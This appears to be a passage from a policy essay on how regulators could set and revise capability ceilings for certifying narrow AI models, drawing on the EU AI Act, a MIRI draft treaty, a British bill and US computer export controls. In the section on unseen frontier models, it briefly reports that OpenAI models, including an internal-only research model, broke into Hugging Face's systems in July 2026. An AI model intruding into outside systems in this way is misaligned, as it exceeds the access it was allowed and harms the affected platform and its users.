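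The Act's reasoning also rests partly on absolute capability. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory notes that accompany the Act, states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". That fits a definition based on the most advanced models only if danger begins roughly at the frontier. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so once the frontier moves far enough, an old model stops posing systemic risk by definition, although it can do everything it could before. This may be tolerable in the EU, where the developer is freed from some extra duties but keeps the basic ones. Under a halt, the same reclassification could exempt the model from a ban.

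"Most advanced" is also vague, since it could mean the best three models or the best thirty. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, suggests that the regulator pick a reference model it considers borderline and compare other models with it on a basket of benchmarks. The study combines the results using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across the models.

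The proposal's example uses four benchmarks, weighted 3.27 for hard science questions (GPQA-diamond), 2.60 for general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), 2.30 for mathematics (MATH-level-5) and 1.98 for programming (HumanEval). To score a model, the regulator multiplies each result, written as a fraction, by its weight, adds the four products and subtracts 5.25. A model that got 80% on all four benchmarks would score 2.87. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the example reference model, scores 0.99, which a model would match by getting about 61.5% on all four. The regulator would review the reference model, the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, and some models would leave the regulated group as the threshold rose.

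Hobbhahn and colleagues do not require testers to give models the best possible tools, because they only need to find relative differences. This could be an advantage of a relative ceiling. If testing without the best tools lowers both scores by a fifth, the protein model gets 28% and the best general model gets 72%. The ceiling falls to 36%, so the protein model still passes.

But careless testing could hide much more of the protein model's ability than of the general model's. The developer of a general model has usually worked hard to bring out its abilities before examiners test it, while two days of extra training could raise the protein model's score from 35% to 55%. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect developers to avoid low scores because they make a product look bad, but a company whose customers only want proteins would have little reason to worry about that.

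### How many models the line catches

A fixed limit that covers a few exceptional models today may cover many ordinary ones in a few years. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how quickly this would happen to limits on training compute. They compared fixed limits with "frontier-connected thresholds", which cover every model whose training compute is within a certain factor of the largest training run to date.

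They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that developers would spend 40% of it on training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% afterwards. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions, which gave the 90% ranges below, with medians in brackets.

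| | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year | 32–64 (45) | 51–119 (77) | 103–306 (165) |
| All models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of the year | 3–11 (7) | 12–38 (24) | 45–148 (81) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run | 7–25 (14) | 6–29 (15) | 7–35 (15) |

The medians in the bottom row stay between 14 and 16 throughout 2025–2028, while the totals above the fixed limits keep climbing. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the upper rows count all models so far and the bottom row counts a single year's. But going by the medians, about 48 new models would pass 10^25 in 2028 alone, still three times the 15 near the frontier.

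The bottom row is steady largely because of the assumptions. If the largest run always takes about the same share of training compute, there is always room for about the same number of runs near its size, however much the total grows. The historical counts of 7, 19, 16 and 11 models for 2020 to 2023 offer some support. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 11 models a year above a tenth of the largest run by 2030, but gave 3 and 56 as plausible extremes.

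These forecasts are now more than a year old. Epoch AI's public list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP runs to the middle of 2025 and has 33 entries, plus 22 models that might belong on it. By then, the count had already reached the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025. That count is only a minimum for 2026, and it is well below the forecast of 51 to 119. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. If that happened, the total is probably within the 2026 range.

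The forecast for 10^26 looks less secure. Epoch AI lists two models above that level, while Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, although each earlier GPT model had used far more than the one before. A ceiling pegged to the largest training run would not have moved when GPT-5 came out, but one pegged to capability would have.

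More models mean more work for whoever has to examine them. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin. That is more than two people for each new model if 15 arrive in a year, and fewer than one if 48 do. But a small caseload doesn't show that the models outside it are safe. Kumar and Manning say the choice between an absolute and a relative threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from the amount relative to the frontier.

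Their forecast also assumes no halt. A treaty like MIRI's would stop most of the training runs in the upper rows of the table, and the number of applications for a certificate would depend on the treaty's compute limit, whichever kind of ceiling the examiners used. A more relevant version of the concern is that models may gain general ability as a by-product, with little extra effort. If future protein models all reach 35% from the text around their data, a fixed ceiling of 30% would refuse most of the field.

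### Above, at or below the frontier

A regulator who sets a ceiling relative to the frontier still has to decide whether to put it above, at, or below the frontier. Heim and Koessler describe these three positions using 2024 figures. A line above the frontier, at 10^26 FLOP or more, would cover only future models, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did. It would spare nearly everyone, but might miss a dangerous model that already existed. A line at the frontier, between 10^25 and 10^26, would also cover the best existing models, as the EU Act does. A line below the frontier, between 10^24 and 10^25, would leave a large margin of safety, but would burden companies whose models later proved harmless. Heim and Koessler call this last position very cautious, but think it could become justified if society fails to adapt as models improve.

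All of this concerns which models deserve a closer look, where a mistake wastes an examiner's time or delays an inspection. A narrow-AI certificate, by contrast, lets a developer do what the law forbids to everyone else. A ceiling at or above the frontier would exempt almost every general model, so the ceiling would have to be well below the frontier, for example at half the best score. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is at the bottom edge of Heim and Koessler's most cautious band.

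### The same model in two different years

A ceiling set at half the frontier score is 45% when the best general model scores 90%, so the protein model passes with 35%. It would have failed when the best general model scored 60% and the ceiling was 30%. It starts to pass when the frontier score reaches 70%. A company could be refused a certificate, wait for someone else to release a better general model, and then get the certificate by resubmitting the same model unchanged.

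Supporters of the peg would say that the outside world has changed and that the regulator should consider this. That is a fair answer if the certificate measures added risk, but it is harder to accept if the certificate has to show that a model is narrow, because the protein model is just as general in both years.

If the frontier keeps advancing, a ceiling set relative to it will eventually pass any general model, so on its own it can't distinguish a narrow model from an old one. For example, a regulator could require a model to score at least 30 points below the leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. (A ceiling of half the leading score would be meaningless, because the index has no natural zero.) When GPT-5 led with 150, the ceiling would have been 120, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have failed with 130. After GPT-6 Astra reached 166, the ceiling would have been 136, and Claude 3.5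 Sonnet would have passed, even though it was one of the best general models of 2024 and had not become any narrower.

Percentage scores have the opposite problem, because they can't go above 100%. A ceiling set at half the frontier score therefore can't exceed 50%, however good the best models become. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the top three models are within one percentage point of its maximum score. Switching to a harder test would let the ceiling rise with the frontier again, but it would also change the protein model's score, possibly by a different proportion than the frontier score.

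### What a halt does to the peg

The frontier has been moving so far, but it would stop if governments banned new general models and left the existing ones in use. The best score would then stay at 90% and the ceiling at 45%, so the threshold set relative to the frontier would become an absolute one.

The 45% ceiling would reflect when governments signed, not a judgement about what is safe. If they had signed when the best score was 60%, the ceiling would be 30%. Each improvement during the negotiations would raise the ceiling, so a company that wanted a more generous exemption would have a reason to release its best model before the signing. The ceiling might also rise after the halt. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that better prompting, tools and fine-tuning can improve a finished model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If such work raised the best existing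 model's score from 90% to 96%, the ceiling would rise to 48% without any new training run.

A stricter halt would take the top models out of use, as the American bill might do by banning possession of any system with a precursor trait. If the best remaining model scored 60%, the ceiling would fall from 45% to 30%, and a protein model that had passed with 35% would no longer qualify. Hobbhahn and colleagues call lowering such a line "counter-intuitive" because models keep improving, but they were writing about an open market, and that reason would not apply under a halt.

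The two main arguments for the peg lead to different ceilings in this case. Under the added-risk argument, the ceiling should fall, because a 35% model adds more risk when people can no longer get a 90% one. The ceiling should probably stay where it was under the argument from defences, because hospitals that have prepared for 90% models keep their defences when those models disappear. A regulator would have to decide which argument the peg was based on, though the choice hardly matters while the frontier is rising.

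A ceiling set at half the best current score could eventually remove every useful model. The best remaining model always fails, because any score above zero is more than half of itself. If the regulator withdrew that model and recalculated the ceiling, the next best would fail too, and so on. To prevent this, the rule would have to leave certified models out of the comparison or keep using the best score from before the withdrawals. The second option would make the threshold absolute again.

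### A frontier that outsiders cannot see

A pegged ceiling also requires the regulator to know the best score. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Unreleased models can still have effects outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident.

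Suppose the best public model scores 60% and a secret one scores 80%. The ceiling is 30% if the regulator counts only public models and 40% if it counts both, so the protein model's certificate depends on a score that outsiders have never seen. Ignoring the secret model at least makes the ceiling too low, which would cause wrongful blocks more often than false certificates. But the company with the secret model can choose when to raise everyone's ceiling by releasing it.

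Supporters could reply that only released models should count, since criminals can't rent an unreleased one. This fits the added-risk argument well, but less well if someone steals an unreleased model or, as in the Hugging Face case, the model acts outside the laboratory. Counting only released models also lets companies control when the ceiling changes. Averaging the best scores over the previous two years would reduce the effect of any single release.

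Alternatively, the law could require laboratories to let the regulator test their unreleased models. Stan reports that the Commission would gain the power on 2 August 2026 to demand access to frontier models, and Andrš argues that models used only inside a company may still fall under the AI Act. The legal position is uncertain, because Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The definition of high-impact capabilities also refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, and a laboratory that never tested a secret model might argue that it had recorded none. A treaty's wording could close both gaps, but inspectors would still have to find the models.

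Pegging the ceiling to the best open-weight model would avoid most of these problems. American and Chinese inspectors could both download and test the model without entering a laboratory. Copies would survive if the developer withdrew the model, so the ceiling wouldn't fall. The developer could still raise the ceiling by publishing stronger weights. If a halt made that illegal, the last legal release would set the ceiling until the halt ended.

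## The case for ceilings that are revised over time

Scher and colleagues call the numerical limits in their draft treaty guesses and say that many of them need further study. A regulator choosing the first ceiling for a narrow-AI certificate would be guessing too. Supporters of revision conclude that the first number matters less than the procedure for changing it. If a ceiling of 30% proves too high, the damage depends largely on how long it stays in place.

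Suppose researchers find that models scoring 25% outside their field can already do serious harm. If the regulator reviews the ceiling every three years, it might not consider the finding for almost three years. The average delay would be eighteen months if the finding were equally likely to come at any time. Reviewing the ceiling every six months would cut that average to three months. The same delays apply when the ceiling is too low and harmless models keep failing.

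Heim and Koessler give reasons both to lower and to raise a compute limit over time. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the limit. But better algorithms also put dangerous abilities within reach of more small companies and universities, and the cost of regulating them all is a reason to raise it. Cheaper chips are only a reason to raise the limit, because a training run of a given size produces the same model whatever it costs. A ceiling on ability avoids some of these pressures, but it may still have to change as people learn which abilities are dangerous.

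### Calendars, triggers and expert judgement

If reviews happen on fixed dates, somebody has to look at the ceiling even when nobody is worried about it, and companies know when it might change. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, provides for periodic review. But evidence doesn't arrive on schedule. Heim and Koessler suggest examining a compute threshold at least every couple of months, which would shorten the wait after new evidence appears but leave officials little time to learn more between reviews.

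A trigger changes the ceiling when a stated event occurs. For example, a rule might lower the ceiling from 40% to 30% if examiners find that a certified model can reach 50% with two days of extra training. Because the change is agreed in advance, nobody has to argue for it during an emergency. But the drafters have to foresee the event, and a faulty test can set off the trigger when there is no real danger.

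Experts can respond to unforeseen events and discount a faulty test, but they can also fail to act. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation it adopts itself, but the Act sets no date for doing so and the Commission has been slow to use the power. Heim and Koessler also criticise the Act's grounds for revision. The Act mentions better algorithms and hardware but omits the best reasons for changing the threshold, which are better knowledge of which models are risky and changes in society's ability to cope with them.

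These methods work better together. A trigger could temporarily tighten the ceiling while experts decide whether to keep the change, and a fixed schedule could require them to review it again later.

### The revision clauses step by step

In Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, the technical body can test models that developers have trained lawfully and use the results to judge whether the thresholds need to change. It would also track progress in elicitation. The parties would meet every three years to review the agreement, an interval that Scher and colleagues think may be too long.

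The thirty-day emergency power allows a much faster change. Suppose tests on 1 March show that models trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP are far more dangerous than expected, and the director-general lowers the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 the same day. The change stays if the United States and China both approve it by 31 March, but the limit returns to 10^24 if either refuses. One government can therefore reverse an urgent reduction without showing that the tests were wrong.

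Scher and colleagues point out that requiring consensus protects the treaty from short-term pressure to relax its limits. But a veto protects any existing limit, including one that is too lax.

Other clauses reduce the damage from a veto. Inspectors from both countries must approve each monitored training run, so if China vetoed the lower limit, American inspectors could still refuse Chinese runs one at a time, and Chinese inspectors could do the same to American runs. The technical body can also pause whole classes of runs, with no thirty-day limit, though either country can veto a pause.

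The emergency power covers the FLOP thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of banned research. It doesn't cover a ceiling on ability, because the draft has none. Anyone who added a pass mark to the exemption for narrow models would also have to add it to this list.

ControlAI's British bill requires a review of the precautionary assessment at least every six months. In this document, the minister explains to Parliament which dangers the prescribed precautions address, why they should work and why they are no more restrictive than necessary. Separate regulations set the precautions, including any numerical thresholds. The minister must keep those regulations under review, but the bill sets no fixed interval for this. A minister could therefore update the assessment every six months without ever changing a threshold.

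The bill's emergency power lasts longer than the treaty's. If a precursor skill is approaching a level that threatens national security, the minister can order the developer to stop or change its work, even if the developer has broken no rule. The order can last six months, and the minister can renew it repeatedly by giving Parliament reasons each time. But it binds only the developer who receives it, so a rival with a similar model could continue until the minister issued another order.

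Parts of the bill make tightening easier than loosening, and other parts do the reverse. The minister can add a supplier of computing power to a register of regulated companies by giving notice, but needs Parliament's approval to remove it. Yet the minister also needs Parliament's approval to add a precursor skill to the list. A change to the precautions, whether it tightens or loosens them, stands unless Parliament objects.

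### How American limits on computer exports kept rising

The United States has long experience of revising a technical threshold. In the 1990s it required licences to export computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), because fast computers help in designing weapons. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the limit from 195 MTOPS in 1992. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) announced the first increase.

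In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. The third, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, had separate limits for civilian and military buyers until August 2000. From 1996 onwards, the table gives that tier's limit for civilian buyers. Dates are those of the announcement or rule.

| Date | Limit above which exporters needed a licence | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
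| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | First definition of a high-performance computer |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | New technology and wider uses |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | A Stanford study that judged such computers uncontrollable |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | Rapid technological change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | Industry forecasts for mass-market processors |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | A 26,000-MTOPS computer due in early 2001 |
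| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Rapid technological change |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Servers with 32 Itanium processors |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | A flawed formula, and the spread of computer clusters |

Between 1996 and 2002 the limit rose 27-fold, doubling roughly every 15 months. Officials gave much the same reason each time. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) cites continuing technological advancement, and its *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) cites rapid technological advances.

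GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, shows how officials set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS. Computer companies told the government what they expected to sell in the next six months, including an eight-processor computer with a speed of 26,000 MTOPS, and the government set the limit slightly above that speed. The law required the President to tell Congress about every significant military use of computers up to the new limit. By GAO's count, a study for the Defense and Commerce Departments listed 172 such uses, but the President's report listed only 22. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on computers with speeds between the old limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one.

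The limit was absolute on paper, but by 2000 officials were in effect pegging it to the mass market, treating each new product as a reason to raise it. They had a serious argument for doing so, because engineers were already linking ordinary computers into clusters with speeds of about 70,000 MTOPS, and a country that couldn't buy one fast machine could build a substitute. GAO agreed that clustering had made the controls ineffective, and it criticised the government for saying too little about both clusters and military uses.

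GAO had similar complaints about other increases. Its *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford study behind the 1996 change lacked evidence for its conclusion that the computers were uncontrollable. The government again cited the availability of such machines to justify the rise to 190,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis, but it came out in August, five months after that rise had taken effect.

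The 2006 change replaced the measure itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula counted simple operations common in cheap processors, and could overstate a machine's scientific power by up to a factor of two. It also didn't distinguish ordinary computers from vector machines, a specialised type that matters more for national security. The new formula multiplies a computer's peak speed by 0.9 if it has vector processors and by 0.3 if it doesn't. The limit of 0.75 therefore corresponded to about 0.83 trillion operations a second for a vector machine and 2.5 trillion for an ordinary one. Officials chose that level partly because Chinese engineers had already built fast clusters from ordinary parts.

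The pattern continued under the new measure. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the government's case for the new limit still didn't fully meet the legal requirements. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the countries that had agreed on the formula decided in December 2009 to raise the limit again.

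Frequent revision also left other rules out of date. One licensing procedure contained its own figure of 500 MTOPS, and the Bureau admitted in 2006 that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it while raising the main limit. A certificate scheme would also contain linked numbers, such as the training compute that triggers an examination and the ceiling the model must then meet.

Supporters of revision can fairly say that a fixed limit would have become absurd, since by 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 limit. But a limit that always moves to just above the next product doesn't control much. For a narrow-AI certificate, the law should therefore specify what justifies raising the ceiling. Evidence that models scoring 35% are harmless would be a good reason, but evidence that many companies now make such models would not be enough, unless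 the certificate's purpose were only to limit added risk.

### What revision does to existing certificates

Suppose the protein model passes at 35% under a ceiling of 40%, and the regulator later lowers the ceiling to 30%. The simplest course is to let the model keep its certificate. Biologists can go on using it, and its developer doesn't lose the money it spent. However, a new model with the same score would fail, and companies that expected a lower ceiling would hurry to apply before it took effect. If the regulator lowered the ceiling because 35% turned out to be dangerous, the exemption would also protect the models that caused the concern.

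Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Their treaty would let people keep using any such models that already exist when it begins, but not give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. A regulator could similarly let the protein model stay in use under its old certificate but limit further training. This would prevent large improvements, but only a very low limit would prevent the two days of extra training that raised the model's score to 55%.

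Retesting deals with that problem more directly. It can also catch a model whose score rises because examiners have found better ways to elicit its abilities, even if the ceiling hasn't moved. But it takes a lot of work. If a regulator has issued 100 certificates and retests every model after each six-monthly review, it has to run 200 examinations a year. The American export controls created a similar burden. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that in January 2002 officials had a backlog of about 700 checks on exported computers, some of them on machines no longer advanced enough to need controls.

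With certificates that expire after two years, the regulator would run about 50 examinations a year instead. To keep its certificate, a developer would have to reapply and meet the current ceiling. If the regulator did nothing, the certificate would end, whereas under a retesting rule it would continue. Expiry is therefore safer when the regulator is short of staff, but a backlog could take a useful medical model away from hospitals. A short extension for developers who apply on time would reduce that risk, provided the regulator could refuse it where there were signs of danger.

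None of these rules works well once anyone can download a model's weights. The export controls covered physical machines, and even those were hard to get back. After Russia installed 16 IBM computers at a nuclear weapons site, American officials negotiated for two years before Russia agreed to move them to a civilian centre. A regulator can't track down and move thousands of copies of a model. It can cancel the certificate and prosecute people who keep using the model, but it should probably set a lower ceiling for downloadable models from the start.

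### Tightening quickly and loosening slowly

Many people would make it easier to lower a ceiling than to raise it, because the harm from lowering it by mistake is usually easier to reverse. A regulator that wrongly lowers the ceiling may take a harmless model out of use for months, whereas wrongly raising it may let a dangerous model spread beyond recall. The size of these losses varies from case to case.

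A mandatory waiting period may not do much to slow the loosening of a ceiling. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before sending computers above a certain speed to third-tier countries. To raise that speed, the President had to justify the change to Congress and wait six months. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the Clinton administration proposed raising the level from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS in July 1999. That increase took effect in February 2000, and the administration immediately announced another, to 12,500, which took effect on 14 August. It had announced further changes by the end of that month, and GAO gives the next notification level as 28,000 MTOPS from February 2001. The level rose 14-fold in about nineteen months, despite a six-month wait for each increase.

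A condition would probably work better than a delay. For example, the regulator could raise the ceiling from 30% to 35% only after independent testers had spent six months trying and failing to do something harmful with models in that range. They would have to report before the decision, and an unfavorable report would prevent the increase. GAO's criticism of the export limits had no such effect.

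The opposite risk is that the ceiling drifts downwards. Suppose the regulator lowers the ceiling by five points after each alarm, there is one alarm a year, and half the alarms turn out to be false. If reversing a mistaken cut takes two years, the ceiling will be about five points too low on average, because an average of one mistaken cut will be awaiting reversal. If it takes six months, the average error is little more than one point. If one government vetoes every reversal, the errors accumulate. After six years, three false alarms would have lowered a ceiling of 40% to 25%, in addition to any justified cuts. The protein model would have failed after the second false alarm.

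Fast tightening therefore needs an end date. The thirty days in the MIRI draft are probably too few, because testers could still be working when the change lapsed. If the change stayed until both countries agreed to remove it, either could use a false alarm to keep the other's models off the market indefinitely. A six-month limit, as in the British bill, seems a reasonable compromise. Testers would have time to examine the danger, and after that the stricter ceiling would continue only with both governments' consent. One government could still veto a justified change, but only after seeing the evidence.

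### Lobbying, long projects and distrust between states

Critics argue that a ceiling open to revision invites companies to lobby for a higher one. The export limits support this worry, since manufacturers wanted higher limits and supplied the forecasts that officials used to justify them. Companies can also lobby a legislature to raise a fixed ceiling, but they have to persuade more people, while a regulator who reviews the number every six months gives them two opportunities a year. Independent testing would help, as would a rule that commercial demand can't justify an increase, but neither would stop a company from financing friendly research or hiring former officials.

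A laboratory might spend three years building a protein model and find that the ceiling had fallen before it finished. If the regulator reviewed the ceiling every six months and had a 10% chance of lowering it each time, the chance of at least one cut in three years would be 47%. A single review after three years might be just as likely to produce a cut, because more evidence would have accumulated by then, but the laboratory would know when a cut could come.

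The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by fixing the ceiling for each project when it authorises the training run. It would then lower that ceiling before the certificate came up for renewal only if new evidence pointed to serious danger. At renewal, the model would have to meet the ceiling then in force. Companies can also protect themselves by aiming for a score well below the ceiling. A model that scores 20% would still pass if the ceiling fell from 30% to 25%, while one that scores 29% would not. But if general knowledge makes the model better at biology, aiming for a lower score would make it less capable in that field.

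When countries have agreed on a limit, a change proposed by one can look like cheating to the others. The United States and Japan had coordinated their controls on supercomputer exports since 1984, but in 1993 the United States raised the limit in their joint agreement to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's consent. Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500. If the American government proposed a higher ceiling for narrow AI just as an American company was about to exceed the old one, Chinese officials would have good reason to be suspicious.

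States can revise a ceiling jointly. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, agreed in December 2005 on the formula that replaced MTOPS, and the United States adopted it four months later. Joint revision is harder under a treaty that a state can't easily leave. Scher and colleagues would let a state withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it would have to disable its large clusters of AI chips or hand them over. Few governments would accept that penalty if others could permanently change the ceiling without their consent, so states will probably agree to a revisable ceiling only if each can veto such changes.

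## The case against a single pass mark

Under a ceiling of 30%, whether fixed, pegged or revised, a model that scores 29% gets a certificate and one that scores 31% does not. Yet a score of 31% could come from a model that knows a lot of harmless trivia or from one that writes good attack code. Critics of a single pass mark agree that examiners need tests, but they want a person to make the decision, using the score as evidence.

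### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability beyond which a developer must add safeguards. A risk threshold sets how likely and how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. A risk threshold for AI might limit how much a model may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

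A ceiling of 30% outside biology is a limit on capability. Koessler and colleagues regard capability as an imperfect guide to risk, because harm also depends on how many malicious people can use the model and how well society has prepared. They consider risk thresholds better in principle, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and capability is easier to test. They therefore recommend using a risk threshold to help set the capability threshold, then relying mainly on the capability threshold.

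The method has three steps, illustrated here with hypothetical figures. First, governments choose a risk threshold, such as that no certified model may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. Second, analysts build a risk model of how the AI's abilities could lead to that harm. Suppose they estimate that 20 criminal groups a year would use the protein model if its weights were free to download, and that a programming score of 35% would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 100,000. Together the groups would add 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. A model scoring 30% might add only 1 in 400,000 per group, or 1 in 20,000 in total, half the limit. The third step is to find the score at which the risk reaches the limit, which in this example is between 30% and 35%.

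If the company instead kept the weights on its own servers and checked its customers, perhaps only two of the groups would get access. The same 35% model would then add 1 in 50,000, well within the limit. But if the analysts had underestimated the number of groups tenfold, even the 30% model would add 1 in 2,000 when its weights were free to download. Because errors of that size are quite possible, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them.

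A risk threshold also lets a regulator compare different dangers. A ceiling of 30% on test scores in both programming and chemistry may permit far more risk in one than in the other. Setting the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But a risk threshold gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, so somebody else should probably estimate the risk.

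### A grey zone from 25% to 45%

Setting two thresholds can leave room for examiners' judgement. A model passes at 25% or below and fails above 45%, and examiners review any model in between more fully.

Other industries have a similar middle band. Koessler and colleagues give the example of Britain's nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they can stop when the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

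A company whose model fell in the grey zone might similarly have to remove general ability wherever it could do so with little loss to the model's main task. Leaving computer code out of the training data might barely affect a protein model, while leaving out chemistry papers might ruin it. Critics of the nuclear rule call it vague and say that it encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation, and they could object to a "little loss" standard on the same grounds.

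The protein model scores 35%, so it goes to review. The examiners try harder to bring out its abilities, look at each subject separately, and test whether it can do useful work outside biology. The result depends on what they find:

- Weeks of effort raise the score only to 37%, no subject stands out, and the model can't finish even simple programming jobs. The examiners certify it.
- The average hides 80% in programming. The examiners refuse the certificate.
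- Two days of extra training raise the score to 55%, which is above the upper line. The examiners refuse the certificate, at least if users would be able to do that training themselves.

The model would have failed in all three cases under a single ceiling of 30% on the original average, and passed in all three under a ceiling of 40%.

The review helps only with models that are sent to it, and a model that is strong in one subject outside its specialty can still avoid review if its average is low. If the regulator applied both thresholds to the model's highest score in any outside subject instead of its average, a protein model that scored 80% in programming would fail immediately, and one that scored 35% in every outside subject would still be reviewed.

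A grey zone also has two cutoffs instead of one. Crossing the lower cutoff matters less than crossing a single ceiling, because a model that scores 26% instead of 25% faces a delay and further questions but can still pass. At the upper cutoff, one extra point still rules out a certificate that the model could otherwise have received.

The zone has to be wide enough to allow for random error in the scores, but widening it adds work for examiners. Suppose a basic test takes one examiner a week, a full review takes ten more, and 25 of 100 applicants fall in the zone. The regulator needs 350 examiner-weeks, compared with 100 for basic tests alone and 1,100 for giving everyone a full review as well.

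### Certificates with conditions

A regulator could also issue several kinds of certificate, with stricter conditions for more general models. Koessler and colleagues describe stacking thresholds in this way, so that crossing one might require more thorough tests or the approval of a regulator. The protein model might face these tiers:

| Score outside biology | What the certificate allows |
|---|---|
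| 25% or below | The company may publish the weights. |
| Above 25%, up to 40% | Customers may use the model on the company's servers but can't retrain it. |
| Above 40%, up to 45% | Only named laboratories may use it, under supervision and with logs open to inspectors. |
| Above 45% | No certificate. |

Which score should count depends on how the company releases the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can spend two days on extra training, so the relevant score is the 55% reached after that training, and the model fails. If customers can only send questions to the company's servers, the relevant score is the 37% that examiners reached with better prompts and tools, and the model qualifies for the second tier.

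Under European rules on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Two days of training would almost certainly use much less, so a certificate scheme that borrowed this rule would miss the change that takes the protein model from 35% to 55%.

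The Commission also refuses to count safeguards when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk, reasoning that a model with safeguards still poses risks that somebody must keep assessing. This concern applies to tiers too. The protein model's second-tier certificate depends on the company guarding the weights, and a thief who copied them could have a 55% model within two days. Security inspections would reduce the risk of theft, and the certificate could lapse if the company broke a condition, but cancelling it wouldn't recover the stolen copy. Conditions therefore do more to justify certifying a model with middling scores than to justify raising the upper line.

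### Thresholds as evidence in the British bill

A law can keep one threshold, rather than adding more, and treat the result as a rebuttable presumption. The result then stands unless someone produces good enough evidence against it.

Section 13(3) of ControlAI's bill gives numerical thresholds even less weight. Ministers may prescribe them, but meeting one counts only as "evidence (but not conclusive evidence)" that a precursor skill has materially improved. Suppose the threshold is a rise of five points on a hacking test, and a new version of a model gains six. The developer could argue that the score rose because examiners had given the new version better tools. If the model gained only four points, an expert could still judge the improvement material.

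The clause treats a high score as evidence of improvement, but does not treat a low score as evidence that nothing has improved. This suits a test on which the developer benefits from a low score. Section 8(3) is closer to a true presumption. A developer's breach of the prescribed precautions is enough to establish recklessness if the breach is materially connected with the risk of superintelligence, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

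### How the European Commission defines a general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it sets no score for either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) add a numerical indicator. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

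The figure is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a large amount of data. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. The Commission says it raised the figure after discarding several smaller reference models, which academics and non-profit groups had trained purely for research. The threshold was still 10^23 at the end of July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

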